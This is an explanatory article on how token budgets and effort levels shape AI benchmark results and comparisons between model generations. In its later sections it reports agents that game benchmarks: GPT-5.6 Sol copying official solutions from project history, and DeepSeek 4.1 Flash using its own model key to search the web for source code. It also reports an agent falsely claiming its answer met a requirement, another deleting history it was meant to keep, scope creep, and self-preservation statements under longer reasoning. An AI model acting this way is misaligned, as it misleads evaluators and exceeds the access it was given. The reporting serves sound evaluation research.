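If the limit is low, the tester pays for attempts that stop before they get anywhere, while at a high limit much of the money goes to runs in which the model made a fatal mistake long ago. Both organisations found that the cost on their difficult tasks fell and then rose again as the limit increased. In this example, a tester who wanted to know everything the model could do would still choose the high limit, even though it isn't the cheapest, and find four more successes.

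The March results came from too few runs to give precise success rates, and AISI couldn't fully separate the models' abilities from the effect of the software around them.

### Tokens and human working time

AISI compared the tokens models needed for a task with the time a skilled person would need, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each task, it counted only the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens. Token use rose steadily with human time on both sets. Wasteful runs can't easily explain this pattern, because AISI used only the most efficient success on each task.

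AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. The token counts in this guide grow faster than human time, while the curve AISI fitted to its data grows at most in proportion to it. Individual tasks also vary a lot, so neither the guide nor the curve is precise enough to set the budget for a particular task.

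AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million for each hour of expert work. With a limit of 10 million, no model would have completed the attack, even those that could do so with more tokens. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The simulated network has no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

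A single token limit for a whole test therefore leaves plenty of room for the short tasks but cuts off attempts at the longest ones, which are the tasks that show the limits of a strong model's abilities.

### Time horizons at different budgets

Time horizons depend on results from long tasks, so they are especially sensitive to token limits. For cyber tasks, AISI usually reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. At 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

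AISI keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. Even with the small budget, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth when AISI removed the limit. In May, AISI said that success rates without the limit were too high for it to calculate a horizon.

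By July, it had estimated horizons at larger budgets by fitting a statistical model to all of its runs, counting any success that came after a given token limit as a failure. At the frontier, raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the 80% horizon about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. At one doubling every 4.7 months, models would have needed about 13 months of progress for the same increase.

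The 14-hour estimate is rough. In May, the longest task in AISI's set took experts 12 hours, so unless it has added longer ones, the estimate is longer than any task AISI tested. The estimate also relies heavily on the few tasks of eight hours or more, and human experts had attempted only some of those.

A larger budget also changes how fast the horizon seems to grow, because newer models make better use of it. Suppose a model from a year ago has a horizon of 15 minutes with the small budget and 30 minutes with the large one, while a current model has 2 hours and 14 hours:

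| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Model from a year ago | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Current model | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Growth over the year | 8-fold | 28-fold |
| Time per doubling | 4 months | 2.5 months |

In this example, the trend is 60% steeper with the large budget. AISI found about the same increase for models released over the past year when it raised the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. Two forecasters studying the same models could therefore disagree about the speed of progress simply because they used different token limits.

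A study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research also measured a longer horizon with a larger budget. With 2 million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of about three hours on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A summary titled *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* adds that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the testers repeated its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. Some of that rise could come from the second attempt, since a model may pass a task it has just failed even with the same budget.

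### What METR has found about software tasks

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of progress on long software tasks, and METR has tried to keep token limits from affecting them. In its original 2025 study, METR set the limits high enough for success rates to level off. METR still checks whether each model had enough tokens before publishing a result, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

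METR's clearest published test is from November 2025, when it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations. The model made some use of the larger budget but gained only modestly beyond 5 million tokens. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR plotted horizon against tokens for several models and concluded that they were unlikely to benefit from larger budgets. Some models' scores jumped right at the end of the budget because the software reminds a model to submit its work when it's about to run out of tokens, so these jumps are little evidence of the value of the extra tokens.

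The choice of agent software mattered more in that evaluation. With OpenAI's Codex software instead of METR's, the model's horizon seemed to fall below an hour, though METR couldn't test both on exactly the same tasks.

METR's result and AISI's can be reconciled. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person two or three hours needs a few million tokens. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lacked the skill for most longer tasks, its curve would flatten at around 5 million tokens whatever the limit. A model that can handle 15-hour tasks would need more tokens before its curve flattened. METR's test therefore supports a limit of 5 million tokens for models of late 2025, but not for later ones. METR's current tasks are also poorly suited to testing whether that limit is enough for later models, because they can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

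METR researchers have since become less sure that extra tokens soon stop helping. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a 2026 post on the blog joelbkr, they write that the limits are "currently unclear to us at METR". On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they had expected the models of the time to quickly stop improving, but to their surprise the best score kept rising as they collected more attempts. Single attempts usually leveled off, but an agent can see its own score on these tasks, so a simple program could restart it several times and keep the best result.

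The post also gives examples of tests where agents get, or use, far less than the people they're compared with:

- On **PostTrainBench**, an agent has 10 hours to improve a small language model. Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after 2 to 4 hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.
- On **PaperBench**, which asks for a replication of a research paper, the human experts had four times as long as the agents and scored about twice as high as the best one.
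- On **WeirdML**, agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of work.

PostTrainBench shows that raising a limit may not be enough, because an agent can stop long before reaching it. The post doesn't include new runs with larger budgets to test its prediction that scores on these tests would rise.

### MirrorCode and budgets of billions of tokens

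To find out what agents can do with weeks' worth of work, Epoch AI and METR built a test with much larger budgets. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 programs that an agent has to rebuild from scratch, including command-line utilities, cryptography tools and interpreters for programming languages. The agent can't see the original code or use the internet. Its version has to produce exactly the same output as the original on a series of tests, some of which are hidden from the agent. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest programs would take an engineer without AI months to rebuild.

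Many software benchmarks cost between $1 and $10 per attempt. On MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI thinks the same job would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one unusual case out of 2,001 tests, so no model has fully completed the task. On one of the largest programs, one run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

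The models had probably seen some of the original programs in training, since all the code is public. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did. This suggests that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped with some.

Opus 4.7 led the first results with 56%, according to The Decoder, and every model failed on the most complex programs. Those failures may be partly due to the limits on tokens and time. Epoch AI's regular rankings allow 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so a run like the 19-day one would run out of time before it was half finished.

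## When does more thinking not help?

More thinking doesn't help if a model already solves a task at low effort, and it helps little if the model needs information it doesn't have and can't work out. It can also lower a score, either because longer reasoning leads the model to a wrong answer or because an agent works differently at higher effort. Many reported declines could be due to chance, but a few are too large for that.

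People use "overthinking" to mean both generating more tokens after the model has solved a problem and abandoning a right answer for a wrong one. The first wastes money and time, but only the second makes the model less accurate.

### When low effort is already enough

A model that scores near the maximum at one effort level has little room to improve at the next. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and max effort. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max. A benchmark is called saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum. An unchanged score on a saturated benchmark doesn't show whether more thinking helps with harder problems.

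The most detailed study of effort levels is *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (October 2026). Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran eight models on four benchmarks and changed only the effort level. They ran each of 30 AIME problems ten times and each GPQA Diamond question four times. Agent tasks cost more, so they ran 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and a sample of 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks only once per level. They skipped max effort for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because of the price.

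These are the scores of five of the models at low effort and at the highest level tested. An asterisk means that the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores don't overlap, which is a strict standard.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 91.0% → 93.1% | 76.4% → 82.0% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% → 96.7%* | 81.8% → 90.0% | 49.4% → 70.8%* | 47.7% → 56.8% |
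| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3% → 97.3%* | 78.8% → 90.0%* | 57.3% → 75.3% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% → 90.7%* | 84.2% → 94.3%* | 77.5% → 73.0% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| Inkling | 77.7% → 94.3% | 65.3% → 87.9%* | 31.5% → 37.1% | 25.0% → 54.5%* |

The last column uses a version of the test that stops agents from looking up existing solutions, for reasons explained below. On the two question-and-answer tests, more effort clearly helps the models that have room to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol gains little because it already gets nearly everything right at low effort. On the agent tests, most of the changes could be due to chance, and some are negative.

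To measure waste, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra effort couldn't improve the success rate. The average cost of these tasks at the highest level was up to 42 times the cost at the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the original SWE-Bench Pro, it rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Longer reasoning caused only part of the increase. The model also took an average of 28.4 steps instead of 14.7, and it re-sent the growing conversation at each step.

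Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort on the agent tasks it always solved. It cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off, because resending the conversation with each call cost more than skipping the reasoning saved.

When a task succeeds, the user can't tell whether a cheaper setting would also have worked. Sun and colleagues compare this to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair, where the owner can't tell even afterwards whether it was needed.

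### Tasks gained and tasks lost

A model can score higher on average with more effort and still fail some tasks it solved with less. Each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, because it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved only five new ones.

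Losses like these can occur even if effort makes no difference. Suppose a model always solves 60 of the 89 tasks, never solves nine, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 20. It solves 70 tasks on average at every effort setting. But in a second run, it will typically fail about five of the tasks it solved in the first and solve about five that it failed.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol fits this pattern. If each changed task were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to eight would happen 58% of the time, so the drop from 76 to 73 is no evidence that xhigh is worse than high.

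Sun and colleagues give the same warning about single runs and checked it against published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per effort level. They counted a task as lost only if all four higher-effort runs failed. Losses still occurred between every pair of neighbouring levels. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh, a difference that chance could explain. Overall, losses were about as common as chance would produce. So a user can't count on a high-effort run to solve everything a low-effort run solved, but the study doesn't show that high effort makes particular tasks harder for a model.

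Some losses may come from limits on each run. Under SWE-Bench Pro's scoring rule, a run that costs more than $5 fails even if its code passes, and Terminal-Bench tasks have time limits. Long high-effort runs are more likely to exceed these limits, just as long answers are more likely to exceed an output cap.

### When thinking can't supply what is missing

More thinking didn't raise HealthBench scores in AISI's tests. The models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, though AISI couldn't rule out other causes. Web research is a related case, since the agent can look things up but first has to find the right source.

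FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, tested several models on more than 150 web research tasks, such as checking facts and finding datasets. FutureSearch's *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance* gives these results:

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% | $0.27 → $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 → $0.55 |
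| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 → $0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 → $0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 → $0.14 |

The title claims more than the figures support. If each of 150 tasks were marked right or wrong, two scores near 50% would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Running both levels on the same tasks reduces that margin, but even half of it would be larger than the biggest change in the table. The higher cost is much better established than any change in accuracy.

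FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* suggests that research agents are limited by how well they find information rather than by how deeply they reason. It argues that at high effort, they second-guess good findings and chase increasingly irrelevant sources. This explanation is plausible, but FutureSearch didn't test it separately, and all of these models are several generations old.

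A newer comparison comes from the developers of Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications. Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, asked agents to add 20 features to an existing application called Fizzy. Each model made three attempts at each feature, first at its default effort level and then at the highest level available:

| Model | Levels compared | Runs that succeeded | Total cost | Could chance explain the change? |
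|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium, max | 0% → 27% | $1.69 → $29 | Very unlikely |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium, max | 35% → 53% | $150 → $398 | Borderline |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium, max | 18% → 28% | $45 → $221 | Yes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | medium, max | 10% → 20% | $158 → $782 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | high, max | 25% → 32% | $591 → $902 | Yes |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | high, max | 12% → 17% | $23 → $33 | Yes |
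| Grok 4.6 | high, xhigh | 15% → 17% | $254 → $395 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high, max | 32% → 32% | $548 → $1,146 | No change |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium, high | 28% → 23% | $175 → $191 | Yes |

The last column comes from a rough test, not from the post. The test treats the 60 runs per setting as independent, although each feature accounts for three of them. By that test, a change as large as GPT-6 Astra's would occur by chance about 4–7% of the time.

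The top setting also increased thinking by very different amounts. OpenAI's models used roughly three to eight times as many reasoning tokens per step, while Claude Opus 5 used about 60% more, Grok 25% more and Gemini only 3% more. Gemini's lower score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of longer thinking. The OpenAI models also started from medium effort, while the Claude models started from high and had less room to increase.

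Claude Fable 5.1 is the best example here of extra thinking not helping. At max effort it failed the same checks on the same features as before, and took about twice as long. That suggests it had misunderstood something about the application or the request, and that more reasoning didn't correct the misunderstanding.

It isn't always obvious whether a model failed because it ran out of turns or because it lacked a skill, but raising the limit can help distinguish the two. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubled the number of turns GLM-5.3 Flash could take on two engineering programs it had failed to build. It then built a working circuit simulator, but after three hours it still hadn't produced a valid result on the other program.

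### When longer reasoning leads a model astray

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find a mistake, but also more chances to talk itself out of a correct answer. Suppose that each time a model reviews its answer, it corrects a wrong one with probability $f$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$. If its accuracy before the review is $a$, its accuracy afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

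Suppose each review corrects a wrong answer with probability $f$ and changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability $b$. After many reviews, accuracy settles at $f/(f+b)$, wherever it started. With $f=0.2$ and $b=0.05$, that's 80%, so a model that starts at 50% on a hard test would improve, while one that starts at 95% on an easy test would get worse.

Real models do turn right answers into wrong ones, as the revision model in Snell and colleagues' experiments did. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes the same problem in reasoning models, which sometimes reach the correct answer, then abandon it and continue reasoning to a wrong one. According to the paper, accuracy rises with output length at first, then falls as the output becomes repetitive.

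The best-known study of this effect looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on several kinds of task:

- **Counting with distractions.** The prompt says something like "You have an apple and an orange", adds up to five irrelevant maths statements or pieces of Python code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two.
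- **Predicting grades.** The model estimates students' grades from several pieces of information, some of which are misleading.
- **Logic puzzles.** The model has to combine many linked clues, each of which rules out some possibilities.
- **Safety questions.** These ask about attitudes such as a wish for self-preservation.

They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one set of runs, the prompt asked for a certain amount of thinking. In the other, the model answered each question five times without any instruction about length, and the researchers compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. On the counting questions, the models reacted differently:

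| Distraction and method | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, requested length | Nearly 100% → 85–90% | Stable | No severe decline |
| Maths, natural length | Similar decline | Slight decline | 70% → 30% with five distractions |
| Python, requested length | Nearly 100% → about 80% | Improved | No clear change |
| Python, natural length | Smaller decline | Improved with one distraction, mixed with more | Stable |

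The test used 500 questions for each number of distractions, so the large declines are more than chance would produce. In its written reasoning, a distracted model often considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant details and tried to use them all.

OpenAI's o3 had a different weakness. When Gema and colleagues worded the counting question like a famous paradox, o3 did better with more distractions than with fewer, at least when the prompt set the amount of thinking. They suggest that the resemblance to the paradox led o3 to treat a trivial question as a hard one, and that the extra text obscured the resemblance.

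In the grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led some models to drop a sensible first guess and rely on the misleading information. Showing them a few worked examples largely fixed this. On the logic puzzles, most models' longer answers were less accurate when length varied naturally. When the prompt requested a length, the results for five of the nine models were too noisy to show a trend. Claude Sonnet 4's answers also expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer.

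Errors that rise with reasoning length are weaker evidence that thinking causes them when the model chooses the length, because a model that has made a mistake may get stuck and keep writing. Requesting a particular length avoids much of this problem, and Claude's accuracy on the counting questions still fell as the requested length increased. But Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the weakness. On ordinary arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer.

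*Lost in the Noise*, a follow-up from January 2026, compared five answers per question in the same way. With the original prompts, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others. When misleading material was added to the prompts, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. This study also didn't control how long the models reasoned, so it can't separate the effect of long reasoning from its causes.

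Nobody seems to have published results for late-2026 models on Gema and colleagues' tasks, so we don't know whether current Claude models still get the apple-and-orange question wrong. But some recent models still do worse on other tests at higher effort.

On one physics test, one model scored higher with more thinking and another scored lower. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models seven images from inside a simulated apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with balloons and pendulums. The images showed its starting state and its state after each of six hidden operations. An answer was correct only if it identified all six operations. On the same 200 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%.

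In a rough test, changes this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol and 2% for Gemini. Lin and colleagues suggest that more effort can lead a model to attend to more details of an image, misread some of them, and then reason from those errors. But the output limit was the same at both effort levels, so some of Gemini's longer responses may have run out of tokens. Gemini scored 21.5% in the paper's separate main comparison, higher than at either effort level. Either it does best at a level in between, or its scores vary considerably from run to run.

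Results for single types of apparatus are less reliable because each type has only ten questions. GPT-6.1 Sol's score on one type fell from 70% to 50% at high effort, a difference of two questions.

### When higher effort changes what an agent does

An agent at high effort may behave differently, as well as do more of the same. Some of the different behaviors raise its score without showing greater skill, and others lower its score on work that a user might be happy with.

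The clearest case of an inflated score is SWE-Bench Pro. In the original set-up, a software project's stored history could contain the official solution. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. In one example, the agent at xhigh searched the history, copied the official fix over its own file and checked that the two matched exactly. With reasoning off, it solved the same problem from the description and the code, at about a fifth of the cost.

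Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. At xhigh, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Eight tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. At their highest effort levels, all eight models' scores fell by 11 to 30 points, and five of the drops were individually larger than chance would explain.

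The correction also changes how much effort seems to help:

| SWE-Bench Pro version | GPT-5.6 Sol, low | GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | Average gain, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | 77.3% | 26 points |
| Corrected | 59.1% | 59.1% | 8 points |

The averages, calculated from the study's results, compare each model's lowest and highest reasoning levels. About two-thirds of the apparent gain disappeared. Some of it may have disappeared because agents also lost legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 44 tasks. Still, a tester who saw only the original scores would have credited much of the gain to better reasoning.

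In the Rails tests, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash at first succeeded in 12% of runs at its default level and 37% at max, which would have put it second overall. Kryukov and colleagues then found that in 22 of its 60 runs at max, the agent had taken the key that connected it to its own model and used it to search the web for Fizzy's source code. Those runs produced 14 of its 22 successes at max. After they blocked this route, it scored 17% at max, and the remaining difference from its default score could be due to chance.

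High effort also leads agents to check their work more. In a sample of runs, Sun and colleagues found more checking steps at the highest effort level, whether a model solved the task at both levels or failed it at both. The extra checks often made no difference to the result. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest level reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the answer failed the test's check, which the low-effort answer had passed. In another, GLM-5.2 at max effort rewrote a project's history and removed an entry that it was supposed to keep.

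An agent can also lose points by doing more than the user asked for. FrontierCode, a coding test from the company Cognition, measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. The grading covers whether the code works, how good the code is, and whether the agent touched only what it needed to (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A change that fails an essential requirement scores zero.

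Claude Opus 5 scored highest on this test at medium effort, with 53.4%, and its score declined above high effort. Anthropic says that at the upper levels the model tended to make changes beyond the task, such as tidying up nearby code. A short instruction to stay within the task restored performance on most of these tasks, so the model hadn't become worse at programming. This explanation comes from the model's developer, but the fix supports it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the decline exceeds chance.

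The same model benefited from more effort on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult science and engineering tasks. Averaged over five attempts per task, it scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high and 44.4% at xhigh. It scored 43% at max, a difference from xhigh that Anthropic considers within the noise. Opus 5 has no single best effort level because extra work could count against it on FrontierCode, while scores on FrontierBench depended mainly on completing a hard task.

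Published scores often don't show declines like the one on FrontierCode. Lu and colleagues run each model five times at every available effort level and report only the best level. This is fair to models that do best below maximum effort, but picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to inflate the result slightly. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that this version of the test gives zero to runs that looked up solutions unfairly, which reduces the problem found in SWE-Bench Pro.

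### Starting low and trying again

No effort level is best for every task, so one option is to let the model choose. Sun and colleagues asked models to pick the lowest effort level that would solve a given task. The models' choices were not consistently better than levels assigned at random.

A simpler policy, which Sun and colleagues call naïve laddering, worked better. The user runs the task at the lowest effort level, checks the result, and starts again at the highest level only if the check fails. Compared with always using the highest level, this reduced the median cost by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA Diamond and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, counting failed first attempts. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. But for four of the eight models, laddering cost more on that test, by as much as 88%.

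The policy's success rate matched or beat that of the highest effort level for every model and benchmark, but the scoring method guaranteed this. Sun and colleagues calculated the rate from existing runs and counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run had succeeded. The policy's score therefore includes every success of the high-effort run and benefits from a second attempt, so the saving is the informative result.

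To separate the effect of the second attempt, they used the DeepSWE results to compare three policies that each allow one retry after a failure:

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |

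When a model gets two attempts at each task, running both at high effort solves the most tasks. Starting at low effort lowers the average cost per task but solves fewer of them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it cuts the cost by 37% and the success rate by three points. For Luna, the success rate drops by more than 13 points because the first attempt almost always fails.

Whether starting low saves money depends on how cheap the first attempt is and how often it succeeds. If a low-effort run costs $c_L$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a high-effort run costs $c_H$, the average cost of laddering is

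$$c_L + (1-p)\,c_H$$

This is less than $c_H$ whenever $p$ is greater than $c_L/c_H$. For example, if low effort costs a quarter as much as high effort, starting low is cheaper when more than 25% of first attempts succeed. In practice the threshold is somewhat higher, because tasks that fail at low effort tend to cost the most at high effort.

Waiting for a model can cost the user more than running it. Sun and colleagues valued waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, assuming that the user does nothing else while waiting. Including this cost raised the average for GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh from $1.24 to $4.62 on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it always solved. It also increased the model's saving from laddering on Terminal-Bench from 17.4% to 26.3%.

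All of this depends on having a reliable way to check the first answer, which users often lack outside programming.

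## How should two generations of models be compared?

The fairest way to compare two generations is to run both models in the same set-up, at the same series of thinking-token budgets, and compare their curves of score against budget. A single pair of scores isn't enough, because the model that scores higher at one budget can score lower at another.

The right test also depends on what the comparison is for, and different purposes need different tests. A researcher who tracks progress wants to know which model does more with equal spending. Someone with a hard problem and plenty of money wants to know which has the higher peak performance. A customer who never changes the settings wants to know which is better by default.

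### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs an old and a new model on the same tasks at three budgets:

| Tokens per task | Old model | New model | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 40% | 36% | −4 points |
| 64,000 | 44% | 52% | +8 |
| 256,000 | 45% | 61% | +16 |

At equal spending, the old model leads at the smallest budget and trails by 16 points at the largest. If both scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget between the tested points, the models tie at about 25,000 tokens, and the old model is the better choice below that.

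To compare the models at their best, the tester needs to know whether the curves have levelled off. A simple check is the slope at the end of each curve, in points per tenfold increase in tokens:

$$\text{slope}=\frac{S(B_2)-S(B_1)}{\log_{10}(B_2/B_1)}$$

Here $S(B_1)$ and $S(B_2)$ are the scores at the last two budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's June 2026 study, treats a slope below 1 as nearly flat. The old model's slope is 1.7 and the new model's is 15, so the old model's 45% is probably close to its best score, while the new model's 61% is only a lower bound on its best.

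Comparing the models at their default settings can give the opposite result. If the old model uses about 64,000 tokens per task by default and the new one about 16,000, a customer who upgrades without changing the settings will see the score fall from 44% to 36%. Anthropic made a change in this direction when it lowered the default effort from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5.

A tester can also fix a target score and compare how many tokens each model needs to reach it, one of several measures that METR reviewed in July 2026. To reach 45%, the old model needs 256,000 tokens and the new one about 35,000, a seventh as many. But to reach 40%, the new model needs about 23,000 tokens and the old one only 16,000. Their relative efficiency depends on the target score, so no single figure can describe it.

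### Why the gap has no unique split

Now suppose a launch chart shows only the old model at 16,000 tokens and the new one at 256,000. The gap is 21 points, and readers will want to know how much of it comes from the better model and how much from the bigger budget. The answer depends on which one you change first:

| Order of changes | Credit to the model | Credit to the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, then budget | −4 points | +25 points |
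| Budget first, then model | +16 | +5 |

Both rows add up to 21. Averaging them gives 6 points for the model and 15 for the budget, but that is a convention and has no special claim to be right. It is more informative to split the gap into three parts:

$$21 = \underbrace{-4}_{\text{model alone}}+\underbrace{5}_{\text{budget alone}}+\underbrace{20}_{\text{both together}}$$

Nearly all of the gap appears only when the new model gets the large budget. AISI found a similar pattern in maths, terminal and cyber tasks, where newer models gained more from extra tokens. A tester needs scores for both models at both budgets to detect this pattern, including the old model's score at the large budget.

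### Tokens, dollars or time?

A fair comparison needs to measure what each model used, because the same effort level can mean different amounts of thinking in different models. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 is more likely to stop a long task early at low or medium effort. Even within one model, a higher level can cost less. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one set of runs cost $49,791 with reasoning off and $26,098 at max effort, probably because the model wasted fewer moves.

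Token counts are the most direct measure of how much a model wrote, but tokens aren't a standard unit. Companies use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, so the same page can produce different token counts in different models. A token from a large model also takes more computation than one from a small model.

Hidden reasoning makes token counts harder to check. Nous Research's 2025 study, *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, compared the text models returned with the tokens billed. Open models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per billed token, which is normal for written text. OpenAI's models and most of the Claude models returned about 0.3, because users received only a summary of the reasoning. Separate reasoning-token counts were often unreliable too. Some covered only the summary, and others exceeded the total output. Nous Research therefore relied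 mainly on total billed output, which is still the safer figure when the two are inconsistent.

Comparing models in dollars puts input, output and cached text on one scale and reflects what customers pay. But a company can change its prices without changing its model. On Artificial Analysis' index, GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol in tokens but less efficient in dollars, because its price per token was higher. The bill for tokens can also leave out other costs, and METR argues that spending should include everything an agent uses, such as the computers it runs experiments on.

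Time matters most to someone waiting for an answer, and OpenAI used it to compare the same two models on computer tasks. But time depends on how busy the servers are, and it understates work done in parallel. In the o3 preview's ARC-AGI-1 runs, the larger run used about 170 times as many tokens per puzzle as the smaller one but took only 11 times as long.

For two models with the same tokenizer, total tokens are usually the best scale, as long as the tester says whether the total includes input that was sent more than once. For models from different companies, dollars at list prices from a stated date are easier to compare. Most testers can record all three and let readers choose.

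### The case for curves, and the objections

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown proposes plotting models' performance against compute instead of reporting a single number. He argues that performance depends more and more on test-time compute, because longer reasoning, better agent software and teams of agents all let models use more of it, so a single number obscures trends in what models can do. He also proposes updating benchmarks to allow for realistic heavy use. AISI likewise says that a single score "hides a key design choice", namely how much compute an agent may use before it has to stop.

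One objection to comparing curves is that they are expensive to measure. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra once at each of six effort levels in two set-ups, and the 12 runs cost about $358,500 in total. For agents, it is cheaper to read the whole curve from one set of long runs, as AISI does.

Another objection is that a model can often score higher by using more compute. METR quotes a warning by Kapoor and colleagues that accuracy can keep rising with compute, seemingly without limit. Their example is AlphaCode, an early programming system, which solved almost no problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. This is a good argument against ranking models by score alone, but a curve at least shows how much compute each score took. In the worked example, the new model's first 16 extra points take 3,000 tokens each, and its last nine take about 21,000 each.

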